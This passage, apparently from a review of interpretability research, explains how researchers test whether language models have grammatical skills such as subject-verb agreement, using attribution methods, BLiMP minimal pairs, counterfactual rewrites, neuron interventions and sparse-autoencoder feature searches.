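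specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability, across all models with the first behaviour, that the rule correctly identifies that behaviour. Sensitivity is the same measure for the second behaviour. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

This result covers only the worst case, so it leaves open whether the scores are informative about a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For one simple family of polynomials, the sign of the score was wrong for at least a quarter of the models. They also trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes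 did much better on the tabular data but not on the images, and none of the experiments used text.

Words are also discrete, whereas the proof is for continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values, but they don't give the details. A simpler argument may be enough for grammar. When SHAP scores "keys" against a mask token, it runs the model on inputs that contain "keys" or the mask, never on one that contains "key". The path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to "keys" will hardly ever pass through the embedding of "key". Unless something else connects the two words, the score for "keys" contains no information about how the model would respond to "key".

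The theorem does not apply to everything. Plain gradients reliably show whether a sufficiently small change matters, and most methods describe a linear model correctly. Occlusion falls outside the theorem because it lacks completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that simply running the model repeatedly can work. Suppose its output can't change faster than *L* times the change in a feature, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to δ can move the output by ε. A test with *n* runs never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

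1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and the paper's example with ten features needs about 20,000. A question about agreement needs far fewer because the researcher already knows which change matters. Replacing "keys" with "key" takes one more run, which is fewer than an attribution method needs.

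### Minimal pairs

BLiMP consists of minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ as little as possible. It has 1,000 pairs for each of its 67 patterns, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The test uses only the probabilities that the model learned to produce in pre-training, so fine-tuning cannot account for the result. It also covers thousands of sentences, while a local explanation covers only one.

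*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in Transformer models, collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers. The average score was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The median was above 85% for every type of agreement, but below 75% for several areas where grammar and meaning interact, including the rules for what words like "himself" can refer to. Models that did well in one area tended to do well in the others.

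Researchers can rule out more shortcuts by combining different types of sentence, such as two of those in Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will get "The mother behind the cars approves" wrong, because the nearest noun is "cars". Matching the verb to the first noun fails on "The friend that the lawyers like", because the subject of "like" is "lawyers". A model that gets both types right must be doing something better than either rule, or switching between them.

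Test sentences built from templates limit the other step, from familiar forms to new ones. Programs generated BLiMP's sentences from fixed patterns, so a high score may not carry over to ordinary text. In natural text, by contrast, common words and constructions dominate the average, and Kulmizev and Nivre cite work arguing that standard scores of this kind make models look more systematic than they are. They also warn against treating agreement as the whole of syntax. English agreement is mostly a choice between two verb forms, whereas a Basque verb agrees with several parts of the sentence.

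### Edits written by a language model

Hand-written edits to natural text avoid templates but are slow to produce. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write them instead. The researcher first draws a causal graph, a diagram of which properties of a text influence which others. The researcher then prompts the language model to change one property and hold fixed any others that could distort the comparison. Gat and colleagues worked with properties such as the ambience described in a restaurant review.

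For a text *x* with rewritten version *x̃*, the estimated effect on the model *f* is

effect = *f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*)

Averaging the estimated effect over several rewrites of the same text makes it less dependent on the wording of any one of them. Suppose a model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" equals 2.0 after a phrase with a plural subject, and −0.6, −1.0 and −1.4 after three rewrites with a singular one. The rewrites average −1.0, so the estimated effect of changing the subject from plural to singular is −3.0. The average over many texts estimates the effect of the property in general. Positive and negative effects can cancel out in that average, as attribution scores can, so the individual effects are worth keeping. Changes from plural to singular should also be averaged separately from changes from singular to plural.

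Gat and colleagues propose order-faithfulness as a minimum standard for explanations. If a method ranks one change above another, the first must have the larger causal effect. They prove that every method which only analyses observed data fails this standard in some cases. They also prove that explanations from counterfactual inputs always meet it, provided that the rewritten texts lead, on average, to the same predictions as texts in which only the intended property and whatever depends on it had changed. If the language model that writes them also makes the singular versions shorter or more formal, the guarantee no longer holds.

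Grammar makes that condition hard to meet. Making "these keys" singular gives "this key", which changes two words that both show number. The effect of the edit then can't show whether the model used the noun or only "these". Phrases with "the" isolate the noun, because "the" has the same form in both numbers. A parser can check that each rewrite has the intended subject, and people can read a sample for other changes. With those checks, rewrites are the most practical test of whether a skill extends to new forms, because they can cover many more topics and sentence structures than templates do.

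### Changing the model from inside

Edited inputs show that the subject's number affects the verb. They don't show how it does so, or whether the model does the same thing in every type of sentence. A causal intervention addresses both questions by changing the model's internal state. Finlayson and colleagues applied one to subject-verb agreement in Transformer-XL, XLNet and five sizes of GPT-2. They used 300 sentence beginnings for each of six sentence structures.

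They began with the total effect of swapping the subject's number. Let *y* be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by the probability of the right one. Suppose that after "The key to the cabinets", a model finds "is" four times as likely as "are", so *y* = 0.25. The researchers change "key" to "keys" but keep calculating the same ratio, "are" over "is". If "are" is now nine times as likely, *y* = 9. The total effect is

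*y*(swapped) / *y*(original) − 1 = 9 / 0.25 − 1 = 35

A model that ignored the subject would have the same ratio before and after, so its total effect would be 0. This includes models that always prefer the plural and models that make the verb agree with "cabinets".

For GPT-2, the total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb came directly after its subject. If the model's preference for the right form is equally strong for singular and plural verbs, an effect of 3,000 means that it gives the right form about 55 times the probability of the wrong one. Adverbs between subject and verb increased the effect, and phrases with another noun reduced it. Copies of the model with random weights had effects close to zero, so the preference comes from training. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not have consistently larger effects, although earlier work had found that they choose the right form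 more often.

The second step finds the neurons (single internal units) that contribute to the effect. The researchers run the model on the swapped sentence and record one neuron's value. They then run it on the original sentence, set that neuron to the recorded value and change nothing else. If *y* rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.30 / 0.25 − 1 = 0.2. They repeat this for every neuron and compare the 5% with the largest indirect effects in each layer.

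In GPT-2, these effects followed two patterns. When the verb came directly after its subject, they grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the very start and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL behaved similarly. XLNet, which learned from sentences with their words in many different orders, showed one pattern for all six structures. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have separate mechanisms for subjects next to the verb and subjects separated from it.

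If GPT-2 uses one mechanism for agreement when the subject is next to the verb and another when it is not, it may not have a single skill of agreement. The first mechanism could simply copy the number of the preceding noun, which would be correct in every such sentence without any analysis of structure. Only the second would then count as a skill of agreement. Accuracy or attribution scores averaged over all the sentences would not reveal this difference.

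The evidence for two mechanisms is indirect, though, because it comes from the shape of a curve across layers, not from a description of what the neurons compute. Changing neurons one at a time can also miss ones that substitute for each other, just as occlusion missed the repeated letters in Hao's counter network. XLNet's single curve does not prove that it has a single mechanism, because its strongest neurons overlapped less across sentence structures than the other two models' did. The total effects are firmer because they depend only on the models' outputs.

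### Do different constructions share a mechanism?

If a model has a general skill, it should use the same internal parts across different constructions. Separate parts would suggest a collection of narrower habits. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, April 2026) tested this on two areas of grammar.

The first was filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "who" fills a role later in the sentence. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. "The man knows that the teacher liked" is incomplete without an object such as "her". The second was words like "any" and "ever", which usually need a negation, a question or a similar context.

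The researchers replaced the output of one component with its output on the other sentence of the pair and measured how much the odds of the next word changed. Suppose a full stop was eight times as likely as "her" before the replacement and half as likely after it. The odds have changed by a factor of 16, so the score is log 16, or about 2.8.

In EleutherAI's open model Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads had the strongest effects across all seven filler-gap constructions. A control task about capital cities, with a similar distance between the linked words, produced a different pattern. The eight constructions with "any" and "ever" had no common mechanism. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a shared mechanism for filler-gap sentences. During training, the mechanism took longer to develop for rare constructions than for common ones, but it ended up in the same heads.

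The heads are less specific to filler-gap sentences than these results suggest. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the three heads' outputs by up to 1.5, accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap pairs rose or, where it was already near its limit, stayed the same. But accuracy also rose on some subject-verb pairs, though only where a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. The model also did better on McCoy and colleagues' test of the word-overlap rule. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general. If so, the skill is broader than the name "filler-gap mechanism" implies, and tests on filler-gap pairs alone would not have revealed this.

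They also compared their method with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the model's internal space so that changing the representation along it switches the output. This method did well on new sentences with the training vocabulary but much worse on sentences with different words and templates. Simple replacement, which involves no training, gave consistent results on both. Like a trained reading model, a trained intervention can therefore fail by learning the peculiarities of its examples, so it also needs a test on new forms.

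Different types of agreement may use some of the same units inside a model. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues examined seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025). For each BLiMP pattern, they selected the 1% of internal units whose activity differed most clearly between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then counted how many units the selections for two patterns shared. Two random selections would share about 1% of their units.

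| Patterns compared | Units in common |
|---|---|
| Within determiner-noun agreement ("that chair") | 69% |
| Within subject-verb agreement | 40% |
| Within agreement of "himself", "themselves" and so on | 23% |
| Between two of these kinds of agreement | 15–23% |
| Between agreement and other grammar | 6–8% |
| Agreement and swapped words | 13% |

The last row is a control in which the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units almost as much as the least similar kinds of agreement overlapped with each other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues interpret the figures as showing that the units mainly respond to syntax, but the units also seem to respond to a good deal else.

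Switching off the units selected for a pattern lowered accuracy on new pairs of that pattern by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. Across models, the drop ranged from 20.9 points for Gemma to 0.8 for DeepSeek. The test also doesn't isolate the units that patterns share. To show that two kinds of agreement depend on their shared units, the researchers would have to switch off only those units and find that accuracy fell for both kinds but not for other grammar. For this reason, they describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

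### A search for violation detectors

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, set a stricter test in May 2026. They asked whether models contain features that become active when a sentence breaks a rule and lower its probability. They used sparse autoencoders to split the models' internal representations into features, and selected those that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP. If such features are violation detectors, removing them should meet three conditions:

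1. Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and more so than after removing random features.
2. Grammatical sentences stay about as probable as before.
3. The effect is larger on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones.

Across six models with up to 9 billion parameters, between 6 and 13 of the 13 areas of grammar met the first condition with statistical significance. Only one area in one model, GPT-2, met all three conditions. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. A researcher who measured only the effect on ungrammatical sentences would have mistaken these features for an agreement detector.

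The formula for the third condition is stricter than its description. It requires the ungrammatical sentence to end up more probable than the grammatical one, which depends partly on how probable each was at the start. The description implies comparing the changes in probability instead. On that comparison, the reported layers of GPT-2 show a more favourable change for ungrammatical sentences in 12 of the 13 areas, though some of the differences are tiny. The negative result therefore comes mainly from the second condition, which the features usually failed because they affected both kinds of sentence.

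Even then, failing to find a detector doesn't prove that none exists. Hardy and Padó point out that the autoencoders may have merged the relevant features with others, or that the model may spread them over several layers. A model may also not need a detector. It can rank "The keys are" above "The keys is" by making "are" more likely after a plural subject, without representing "is" as an error. The study is evidence against one account of how models handle grammar, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that they can choose the right verb.

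### Where the evidence is thin

Researchers rarely combine these kinds of evidence. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025 and found that only 19% of the studies intervened on a model to see what changed. English was the only language in 69% of the studies, and BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of all the results. Claims that "language models" use a certain piece of grammar are therefore often supported only for BERT and English.

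Success rates in this literature also warrant some caution. Among studies that used probes, 85% reported finding syntactic information. This rate did not clearly differ between areas of grammar, although the models' performance differs a lot between them. Of the 140 studies of internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Graichen and colleagues note that positive findings are easier to publish, but still conclude that the models have learned a substantial amount of syntax.

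Agreement is one of the best-studied topics in the review, while coreference has received very little attention. The methods used for agreement could be adapted to it. For example, a researcher could give a model the passage "Anna wrote to Paul. She was born in Germany" and ask who was born in Germany. Changing "She" to "He" should change the answer from Anna to Paul. A model that always chose the first name, or the name nearest to the pronoun, would give the same answer to both versions. If the answer does change, the researcher can copy internal values at the pronoun from one run to the other to find which components affect the answer. Repeating this with the names in the opposite order, with "the engineer" in place of a name, and with pairs where only the verb changes would show whether those components track who the pronoun refers to or merely respond to "she" and "he".
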